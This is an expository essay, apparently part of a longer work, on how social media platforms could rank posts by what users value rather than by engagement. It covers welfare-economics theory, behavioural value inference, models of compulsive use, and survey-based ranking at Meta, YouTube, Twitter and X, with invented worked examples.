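Ruth prefers the full coverage at night and the summary in the morning. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to judge welfare from choices like hers without first deciding which of them reveals what she really wants. They describe each choice by the set of options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d. This is a feature of the situation that may affect what a person picks but that someone judging her welfare would disregard, such as the time of day or which option is the default. C(X, d) stands for the options she is willing to pick. The rule is:

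x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) in any situation that counts and offers both x and y

An option x is better for Ruth than y if she never picks y when she could have x. If her choices always follow the rankings in the table, she never picks the feed without war news when either of the other feeds is available, so both of those are better for her. The rule doesn't rank the full coverage against the summary, so it eliminates only the feed without war news, which mood sampling ranks first.

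Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never cycles, however erratic the choices, so any finite set has at least one option that no other option beats. They also prove that no other rule of this kind can draw finer distinctions without overruling some choice. But a single exceptional choice can remove a ranking. If Ruth picks the feed without war news just once when all three are on offer, perhaps after a nightmare, none of the feeds beats any other.

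An analyst can reach more conclusions about which option is better by leaving out some of the situations in which people choose. If Ruth's evening choices are left out, the summary is best for her, but if her morning choices are left out, the full coverage is. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude situations in which people misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road are not choosing to be hit by a car. For addiction, they cite evidence that repeated drug use disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards when cues associated with the drug are present. A company that wanted to disregard Ruth's evening choices would need comparable evidence that she misunderstands her options at 9 pm.

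Asking Ruth which of her choices should count doesn't resolve the conflict, because she has to answer before the evening and her answer is itself a choice made in advance. Some people trust such choices because temptation is far away, while others trust choices made at the time because a person fully appreciates what is at stake only then. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle which choices should count.

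*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader criticism that a preference ordering records that someone ranks one thing above another but not why, so an addiction, a passing fad and a deeply held value can look identical. The paper argues that economists fix this only by bringing in outside judgements, for instance about which conditions are ancillary. Under Bernheim and Rangel's test, a condition is ancillary if an outsider choosing for the person could not reproduce it. An outsider can pick a red car for Ruth but cannot reproduce "chosen by Ruth at 9 pm", so the time of choice is ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel admit that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere. The criticism has more force against the decision about which situations count, because that decision alone can determine whether the summary or the full coverage is better for Ruth.

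Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record what a person cares about, along with the reasons and other values that support it. Ruth's entry might record that she follows the war because she thinks a decent person keeps track of what is being done to others. A ranker could use this to distinguish an accurate report, which serves her value, from the fifth replay of an explosion, which does not. Her viewing time could easily hide that difference.

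They also argue that learning a person's values from preferences requires some theory of value, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite and someone has to decide which ones to ask about. This is a strong argument against treating preferences as neutral data. It applies equally to their own models, because they want to separate values that most people would recognise as legitimate from tastes, fads and addictions, which requires judging what is legitimate. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

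### Whether a company can leave the question open

In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical statement about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "The new feed raises well-being" is a mixed claim. This is true even if the researcher uses the standard questionnaire in her field, because whoever established that questionnaire had a view of what well-being is. Some scientists see their job as reporting results and leave the value judgements to philosophers, as an engineer might when reporting what happens to mood or sleep. Alexandrova calls this attitude a big mistake.

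The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid the problem by estimating how far something meets a given standard without endorsing the standard. A company can do this by reporting only that average mood rose by 0.2 points. But once it launches the feed because of that result, it has treated mood as worth raising. Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science, and proposes that researchers make the value judgements in their measures explicit, check whether these hold up across disagreements and consult the people concerned. The check could free a company from choosing between measures if one feed came out ahead on every plausible one. In Ruth's case, no feed beats another on all five rows of the table.

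Haybron and Tiberius (2012), in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*, argue that respect for persons forbids policymakers to assume any particular view of well-being. They say policy should promote what its beneficiaries themselves see as good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for a follower of Aristotle. They distinguish these "personal welfare values" from mere preferences. They were writing about governments, but the argument seems to apply to a service that ranks posts for people with very different ideas of a good life. If Ruth sees being informed as part of living well, her low mood is not enough to justify removing news of the war from her feed.

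Hersch objects that the approach is either redundant or incomplete. Where the main theories agree, for instance that health usually matters, any of them would give the same advice. Where they disagree, policymakers have to identify which of a person's values concern her own welfare and judge when she is mistaken about it. He doubts that they can do either without a theory of well-being. The objection shows that the approach is not free of theory, but deferring to Ruth is still different from imposing the company's view on her. The company would have to choose what to ask her, when to ask it and what to do when her answers change.

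Hersch proposes a compromise that combines one requirement from each kind of theory. For policy purposes, he defines well-being as "endorsed veridical experiences", meaning experiences of something real that the person endorses. An accurate report that Ruth is glad to have seen would qualify, but the invented ceasefire would not. He offers this definition as a useful guide and does not claim that it is the true theory. It gives no way to decide how much accurate war news is worth an hour of sleep.

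If the company aimed only to prevent harm, it would still have to decide whether Ruth's distress is a harm or part of something she has reason to value. Stray and colleagues add that a rule against false news doesn't determine which true news to show. They also describe a harder case than Ruth's, in which a platform may be able to infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research may show that dieting videos are bad for people like her. They ask whether it would then be reasonable, or even obligatory, to withhold the videos she asks for. Haybron and Tiberius's distinction helps if she wants the videos but doesn't think they are good for her. If she thinks they are good for her, deferring to her means showing them, even if they damage her mood and health. To refuse, the company would have to act on a view of her welfare that she does not share.

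## Inferring what users value from what they do

A company can ask Ruth about only a few of the posts she sees, but it can record what she does with all of them. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) proposed using such records as evidence of what users value, rather than assuming, under revealed preference, that whatever users do is what they want. They treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values a post and 0 otherwise. The system then ranks posts by P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values a post given what they do with it.

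### Working back from one behaviour

The value a user gets, V, can't be observed directly, so Milli and colleagues start the calculation from an "anchor", a behaviour whose relation to V the designer assumes. At Twitter they chose clicks on the "See less often" button.

Suppose people click the button on 10% of the posts they don't value and on 1% of the posts they do. The company also sees that they click it on 5.5% of the posts they reply to. Among those posts, the valued and unvalued shares must satisfy two equations:

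valued + unvalued = 1

0.01 × valued + 0.10 × unvalued = 0.055

Substituting the first into the second gives 0.10 − 0.09 × valued = 0.055, so people valued 50% of the posts they replied to. If they click the button on only 1.9% of the posts they retweet, the same calculation gives 90%. (All these numbers are invented.)

The company cannot observe the 10% and 1% rates either. It has to derive them from how often people click the button overall, by assuming what share of all posts people value and what share of the clicks fall on valued posts. Milli and colleagues assumed that people value half of all posts and that none of the clicks fall on valued ones. If people clicked the button on 5.5% of all posts, those assumptions would imply rates of 11% for unvalued posts and 0% for valued ones. The estimate for replies would stay at 50%, but the estimate for retweets would fall to 83%.

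The method makes three further assumptions about the anchor. People must click it at different rates on valued and unvalued posts, whatever else they have done with the post, because otherwise the equations have no unique solution. No other behaviour may depend on the anchor, which is plausible for a button that people usually press last. And a click must be equally strong evidence about value whatever the person did beforehand, including whether they read the post.

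The example also assumes that people who reply are no more likely to use the button than others with the same opinion of the post. This may not hold, because people who reply have at least opened the post. If opening a post doubled both rates, to 20% and 2%, the same 5.5% would mean that people valued 81% of the posts they replied to. The full method therefore includes a network, a diagram the designer draws to show which behaviours affect which others.

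### What the method found at Twitter

Milli and colleagues applied the method to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for millions of users, not to the main feed. They compared three networks. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given one behaviour.

| Behaviour | Behaviours linked only through value | No link from opening to "See less often" | Full network |
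|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourited | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeted | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingered for over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |

A probability can't be negative, so the first network must be wrong. In the second, most behaviours lowered the probability of value below the starting 0.5. Milli and colleagues then found that people were more likely to click "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they wanted to know what it was before rejecting it. Adding a link between those two behaviours produced the last column. The estimate for lingering went from 2% to 99% on the same data, so the estimates depend on the network as much as on the anchor.

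In the full network, spending a long time in the app was also strong evidence of value after the user opened a notification from the phone's home screen (0.906), but not after a click inside the app (0.641), presumably because the user was already there. A weighted sum could not capture this difference.

To judge validity, Milli and colleagues used a standard handbook on educational and psychological testing, which describes five kinds of evidence. A designer can check coverage and agreement with other measures, as with the school test, and also whether people act for the reasons assumed, whether the estimates relate to each other as expected, and what happens when the company uses them. The researchers tested only the relations among the estimates. Retweets came out above clicks, as they expected, but they had already revised the network once because its results looked unreasonable. The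 revision had a factual basis, but passing the test afterwards is weak evidence that the estimates measure value.

Another assumption deserves more attention than the footnote it gets in the paper. To estimate how often people open notifications they value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with those the algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, so any extra opening of the chosen ones counts as a sign of value. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to get people to open notifications, this step would have reintroduced some of the old engagement objective. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the estimate rough.

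The choice of anchor also partly determines the results. The paper rejects the favourite button because people use it to bookmark posts or to end conversations. But "See less often" is biased too, because someone who replies furiously to an insulting post about an election, and doesn't ask for fewer like it, will look like someone who valued it. This may explain why replies score 0.932, although the paper opens with angry replies as an example of engagement without value. The anchor also records only the reader's rejection, so V excludes harm to the person insulted.

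Choosing a different anchor changes what "value" means. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) used Facebook's "love" reaction as the anchor and scored the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. By that definition, a good report on a famine has little value if readers respond with sadness. They also showed that a behaviour's weight should be its faithfulness to value divided by the variance of its predictions, so an informative reaction that is hard to predict may deserve less weight than a common one. When they re-ranked popular links from 2017 with these weights, the top links contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's fact-checkers, and came from better sources than the top links under Facebook's own weights. This is evidence from outside the model, but it comes from recorded data, and no user saw the new ranking.

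*Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) extends the hidden-variable idea to short videos. Its model adjusts for a video's length, the session and the user's habits, then infers a hidden preference from the remaining variation in watch time and other signals. It doesn't tie that preference to any single survey answer or return visit, so the hidden variable could reflect whatever makes people keep watching, whether or not they are glad they did.

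### When people watch more than they want

Someone may enjoy the first five videos of an evening, watch ten and wish she had stopped sooner. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that learns from her behaviour to a well-meaning host who refills a bowl of crisps because his guests emptied it, when some of them were hoping he would take it away.

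In their model, a user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". While she is interested, each item gives her an average value of v. It also costs her W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. After each item, her interest survives with probability q. Once it has gone, she wants to leave, but each item has a probability p of drawing her straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The expected results of a visit are:

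net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time while she is interested, and the second covers the time after. System 2 anticipates this, so she doesn't open the app if the net value would be negative. The table uses invented settings with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length (items) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
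| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A user whose sessions last six items may be better or worse off than at the start, and the company can't tell which from session length alone. If it keeps making the content more moreish, her engagement rises steadily until she suddenly quits.

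Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is harder to put down may also be better. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.8p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, net value rises from 2.5 to 3.5, and engagement rises too. Beyond that point, engagement keeps growing but net value falls. A company that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.86, where she watches nearly 11 items a visit and net value is zero.

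Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the most engagement can differ from the content with the most value in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can hold people's interest longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising value.

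Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out whether people keep using its app because they are interested or because they are hooked. It can check whether users report more satisfaction after longer sessions. It can also look for longer sessions among fewer users, which suggests that moreish content is driving some people away. It can insert a suggested break, since people who are still interested will carry on and people who are hooked will tend to leave. It can estimate the excess time directly by asking people how long they meant to spend. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret, because people who never open the app have no regret about using it.

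*Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study that used phone data and smartwatches, supports the central idea. The gap between people's intended and actual time on social media explained their regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Regret was also greater when the session displaced something they valued, such as sleep or work, which corresponds to a higher W.

Users may also change their behaviour when they know the algorithm is learning from it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models someone who wants calm music while working but listens longer to lively music once it starts. If lively music keeps her listening twice as long, she has to refuse it more than half the time before an algorithm that maximises listening time will choose calm music. Her refusals are then partly meant to steer the algorithm, so a company that interpreted them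 as dislike would misunderstand her.

### Return visits and ratings

A user's decision to come back may be more deliberate than her decision to keep scrolling. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate value from impulse by the timing of return visits. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Each past visit adds this much to the user's current rate of visiting:

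α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here, s is the time since that visit. The first part stands for impulse and the second for utility. Each part's α sets how many further visits that part triggers on average, and its β sets how quickly the effect fades. The key assumption is that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

Suppose we measure time in days and use their simulation's values, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. Suppose also that a moreish visit has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, while a useful visit has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each triggers an average of 0.5 further visits, so the two would score equally on a count of returns. But immediately afterwards, the moreish visit raises the rate by 1.7 visits per day and the useful one by 0.8. Two days later, the increases are 0.014 and 0.054, so the useful visit has nearly four times the effect.

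Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method can recover both parts given enough data. It can't separate them when they fade at the same speed. One condition is that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, which is hard to reconcile with a feed that updates after every visit. The tests used only synthetic data, and large amounts of it. The experiment on fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions for one simulated user, which would take a real person about 280 years at ten visits a day. Pooling similar users would help, as the researchers suggest.

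Even with unlimited data, the model can be used only to separate a fast part from a slow part, and calling the slow part "utility" is an assumption. If Ruth opened the app every night for years out of a habit she regretted, the model would count her habit as utility. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, but argue that return visits should still be a better guide than engagement.

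Real return visits are also hard to learn from because they are sparse, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). In its data, about 4% of rarely active users moved to sustained higher use. Several shallow signals predicted that change in the opposite direction once the analysis controlled for how many items people had seen.

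Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings instead. They assume that choices and ratings both reflect an item's benefit ("enrichment") and its immediate appeal ("temptation"), but that ratings give more weight to enrichment. In the invented example below, enrichment makes up a quarter of the choice score and three quarters of the rating.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating |
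|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Gambling site, off the platform | 0 | 7 | 5.25 | |

Once the weights are known, a choice score and a rating give two equations for the two unknowns. Recommending the documentary, which has the best rating, would fail because the user would leave to gamble. The cat video would keep her on the platform but give her a value of only 2. The science show would give her 6, but if the platform also offered the cat video, she would choose that instead, so an extra option can leave her worse off.

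In simulations, Anwar and colleagues' method outperformed ranking by clicks or by ratings. One simulation used real film ratings, but its clicks were made up. It also assumed that ratings reflected only enrichment and treated the model's own estimates as the truth about users, so it shows that the method works if the model is right. The researchers also say that the model suits YouTube or Netflix, where people pick what to watch, better than a social feed.

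### What behaviour cannot settle

All these methods depend on an assumption that behaviour can't confirm, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is unavoidable. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of what she wants and how she goes about getting it. Any set of wants fits any behaviour, given a suitable account of how she acts. Ruth may have watched two hours of war news because she wanted to be informed, or she may have wanted to sleep and been unable to stop watching. More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

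Preferring the simplest explanation of a user's behavior doesn't help either. One of the simplest is that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, which is revealed preference taken literally. A company that ranks by engagement is therefore also making an assumption about its users' rationality, and it is arguably less plausible than the assumption that people don't value posts they ask to see less often.

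Researchers can check some of these assumptions against evidence other than behaviour, for example by asking people why they clicked "See less often" or whether they are glad they keep coming back. But the answers could not establish Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that system 2's wants are the ones that count. Accepting that assumption requires the same judgement as deciding whether to follow Ruth's morning choices or her evening ones.

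Platforms can check some of what they infer from behavior by asking users directly, but these checks cover little of what people see. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" correlated strongly with what users did afterwards. The platform showed the question on only about 0.5% of views, partly because it interrupts people.

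## Asking users what they value

To rank by what users say, a platform that shows its satisfaction question on 0.5% of views has to predict the answers for the other 99.5%. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that this uses the same technology as predicting a click. The platform chooses a question, puts it to a small random sample of users, trains a model to predict how any user would answer it about any post, and adds the prediction to the value model.

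### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes these steps for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta reduces the answers to two classes and trains a small model to predict the class, mainly from the behaviour predictions its ranking system already makes.

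People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them, so Meta gives some answers more weight than others. In an invented example, Meta asks 50,000 heavy users, of whom 4% answer, and 50,000 light users, of whom 1% answer, so it gets 2,000 answers from heavy users and 500 from light ones. If 70% of the heavy users who answer and 40% of the light users who answer are satisfied, the raw average is 64%. Counting each heavy user's answer as 25 people and each light user's as 100 lowers the average to 55%. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), a study of survey questions at Meta, uses a more elaborate version that takes account of age, region, activity and time on the platform. But weighting can't correct for differences the company hasn't recorded. If light users who dislike the app are more likely to dismiss the question, 55% is still too high.

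The predictions are far from exact. Meta used to rely on rules of thumb to guess which videos matched a user's interests. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of those guesses and 63.2% of the new model's. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers.

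A predictor this weak is of little use for knowing what one person thinks of one video, but it can still change a feed noticeably because a ranker chooses among hundreds of candidates. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers typically spread) above average. Several platforms found that the same model did better on some subjects than others, so a company may need to collect extra answers about a subject such as politics before it can trust predictions there.

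Bakhshi and colleagues give the rule for adding the prediction to the score. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer:

- when p is above 0.76, the post gains a fixed bonus, α
- when p is below 0.38, the post loses β × (0.38 − p)
- in between, the score stays the same

The table applies this to the three posts from the first section, with invented predictions, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5.

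| Post | Old score | p | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wedding photographs | 0.207 | 0.80 | +0.050 | 0.257 |
| B. Insulting post about an election | 0.317 | 0.20 | −0.090 | 0.227 |
| C. Explanation of a water shortage | 0.088 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.088 |

The wedding now ranks above the insult. The water shortage still ranks last because the rule ignores predictions in the middle, even though most viewers would have given it a positive answer. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosted videos are ones the viewer would have rated positively. For demotions they accepted 60%, so about 40% of demoted videos are ones the viewer would not have rated negatively.

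In a 14-day test, this rule raised sessions per user by 0.030% and cut reports by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. (The paper also calls these percentage points, but sessions per user is a count, so they are presumably relative changes.) Meta reports much larger effects for the Reels model in a test with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta gives no test length or margins of error. The improved ratings are also weaker evidence than better answers to a different question would have been, because Meta had trained the model to predict answers about how well videos matched viewers' interests.

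### How the wording sets the objective

Participants in the workshop often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" For example, a user who enjoys a quarrel could truthfully say that she likes post B and that it is bad for the world. Participants also got different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry and whether it would make people angry. Each wording implies a view about whose good matters and when to judge it.

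| Question | What it is about | What a positive answer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Was this video worth your time? | The viewer's own benefit, looking back | Harm to other people |
| Does this video match your interests? | The viewer's tastes | An interest she would rather not feed |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | The viewer's future behaviour | A habit she regrets |
| Is this post good for the world? | Everyone's benefit | The viewer's own boredom or distress |

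Bakhshi and colleagues compared the first three questions. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries. They tested whether an answer helped predict if the user would return the next day. Without survey answers, their model was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83.0%. Adding "worth your time" left it at 78.0%, and adding interest matching brought it to 78.2%, which was not a significant gain.

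They conclude that the question about returning is the better signal. It does predict return visits better, but the comparison doesn't show that it measures value better. Someone who is trying to give up an app may accurately answer that she is very likely to be back tomorrow. A company that ranks by her answer would be using a survey to pursue the same goal it already pursued through engagement. The paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value", though Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a next-day prediction and a two-week test cannot establish longer-lasting effects.

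When Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question, which doesn't mention truth, in ranking political content in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% over a 15-day test, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. People may recognise some false posts as a waste of time, and false posts may also tend to share a sensational style with other posts that people think poorly of. The figure is compatible with both explanations, and it doesn't show how people felt about the posts that replaced the false ones.

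Facebook also asked users whether posts were "good for the world". An internal analysis found that users rated posts with very high reach "good for the world" less often than average, and "bad for the world" more often. Former employees have claimed that the company chose the question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues add that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention.

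Checking a new measure against older ones is normal practice, and a question that agreed with none of them would be suspect. But if a company chose its question because it agreed with older measures, it can't present that agreement as independent evidence that users want those posts demoted, even though the users answered honestly. The company could avoid this problem by settling the wording before looking at the correlations.

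### What Twitter users said about their feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 to rate individual tweets from their engagement-based feeds. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, covering the screen so that the person could not see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order, and participants rated each tweet on the author's emotions and their own, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

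The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Animosity towards the author's political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling about the other political side | −0.17 |
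| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would make the average tweet in the engagement feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they thought a company that tests for retention would end up promoting pleasant content. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more of the other three emotions in the study, which were anger, sadness and anxiety.

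Both feeds start from the accounts a person follows, so comparing them partly separates the algorithm's effect from the user's own choices. Users rated the algorithm's selection of political tweets lower than the chronological one, so the algorithm wasn't merely finding the angry political tweets they wanted. For tweets in general, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The audit therefore found a mismatch with users' preferences in political tweets, but it doesn't support the broader claim that people dislike what engagement ranking gives them.

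Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's engagement feed. But almost all of the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in Twitter's feed. They detected no improvement over Twitter's feed in how readers felt about either side.

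The simulation may overstate the problem compared with a platform that has millions of tweets to choose from. Readers might welcome civil tweets from opponents, but a pool of twenty, half of them picked for engagement, may contain none. In another version, the researchers broke ties in users' ratings in favour of tweets without animosity instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The rule reflected the researchers' view of a good feed, since users had rated the tied tweets equally.

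In another respect, the simulation makes the survey approach look better than it would be in practice. It used people's actual answers, but a platform would have to rely on predicted answers, which may correlate with the actual ones at only about 0.2. Participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats, and rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets instead, which makes it less likely that readers' own biases produced the results on anger and hostility.

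X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so the exact figures apply to an older feed. The more recent study of 715 X users reached a similar conclusion about outrage. According to Stanford HAI, the For You algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

### One post or the whole evening

A user may find each of ten three-minute videos worth watching but still wish they had spent the half hour sleeping. Item-level surveys, which ask about single posts, can miss this. User-level surveys ask about a session, a week or the service as a whole. For example, Meta's TRIPS survey asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days.

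Asking users about their experiences can reveal harms that classifiers miss, because whether a message feels like harassment depends partly on who sent it and what else is happening in the recipient's life. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common, an improvement that a count of bullying posts might have missed.

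Nobody can tell which of the hundreds of posts in a week produced a user's survey answer, so the company can't easily use it to train a model that scores posts. Two platforms at the workshop instead used satisfaction surveys to judge launches or long-term progress, but most ranking changes had effects too small for the surveys to detect. According to one Facebook document, measures of sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

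A company needs about 157,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. If 2% of people respond, it has to ask nearly 8 million people per group. Narrow questions are more likely to show a change. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but would struggle to raise general well-being, which has rarely changed in live tests. Another platform recommended asking about the last session as a compromise, and some platforms do this when the user next opens the app.

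### How platforms use the answers

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted answers to item-level surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". Both statements may be right, because the workshop drew mostly large companies, which can more easily interrupt users with surveys and collect enough answers.

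Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) mentioned predictions based on surveys, and the Reels model now uses such predictions to find and rank candidates. YouTube described a similar system in 2019, and by 2021 it said it was predicting survey responses for everyone. Its known questions cover satisfaction and qualities such as whether a video was informative or misleading. Pinterest asks about "inspiration" and "relevance", and according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute it uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch and diagnose problems. Used this way, surveys can stop a bad change from launching, but they don't score individual posts.

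X's stated goal is the most ambitious. On 4 January 2025 its owner, Elon Musk, wrote, "Our goal is to maximize unregretted user-seconds." Social Media Today reported that he added that negativity was increasing the total time people spent on X but not their unregretted time. A year earlier, Fortune (2024) reported that he was promoting "user seconds", which count all time, regretted or not.

Total time and unregretted time can move in opposite directions. Suppose a user spends 60 minutes a day on X and regrets 20 of them. If a calmer feed cuts her time to 50 minutes, of which she regrets 5, her unregretted time rises from 40 to 45 minutes. Maximising unregretted time also avoids the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues saw in minimising regret, because a person who never opens the app adds no unregretted time. Still, it counts every extra minute a user doesn't regret as a gain, even if she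 would have enjoyed an evening with friends more.

To pursue this goal, X has to find out which seconds people regret, but there is little public sign that it does. In its risk report for the European Union, X (2025) lists the interests users choose, the accounts they follow and their engagement among the signals behind its recommendations, but no survey. Its ranking model predicts blocks, reports and other rejections, but these concern single posts, so they are at best a rough substitute for regret about time spent.

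*A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the August 2026 code has a slot for a survey at position 12 in the feed, but describes no link between the answers and the score. It reports that each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty, even if the user later regrets watching.

### Where the answers go wrong

Even honest answers may not distinguish good posts from excellent ones. Several workshop participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube has tried to fix this by offering the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which give a satisfied viewer four answers to choose from. A company can still lose that detail when it trains its model. Bakhshi and colleagues merge the top two answers on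 their scale, so a video that everyone rates 4 gets the same training label as one that everyone rates 5.

People may also answer as the person they would like to be. Ruth might say that a long report on a famine was worth her time even though she skipped it after five seconds. (Meta's surveys can also appear after skipped videos.) Asking how a post would affect other people is an old way to reduce this bias, but it doesn't measure what Ruth herself values.

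If a user skips an item but clicks "worth my time" when asked about it, her answer could be better evidence than the skip if it expresses her considered wishes, but not if she only said what sounded respectable. The click alone doesn't show which is the case. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of true satisfaction, which leaves this difficulty unaddressed.

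Surveys are harder to manipulate than most other signals because users can't decide when a question will appear. Anyone can report or block an account at any time, and some people do so to get opponents' posts ranked lower. Creators can still influence survey predictions indirectly. Meta's model relies heavily on predicted behaviour to predict survey answers, so a creator who finds a new trick for getting likes could also raise a video's predicted satisfaction until new answers correct the model.

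Buttons for rejecting a post supply far more data than surveys, and platforms can combine the two. In 2022 Facebook trained a model partly on how users clicked the small cross that hides a post. Using the model in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Some platforms cap how much clicks on such buttons count, to limit abuse.

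## Measuring effects that take months or years

Launch tests, including tests of survey-based ranking, typically last a week or two. That is long enough to measure whether people click more, but it may be too short for someone to tire of a feed and stop opening it.

### When the early result has the wrong sign

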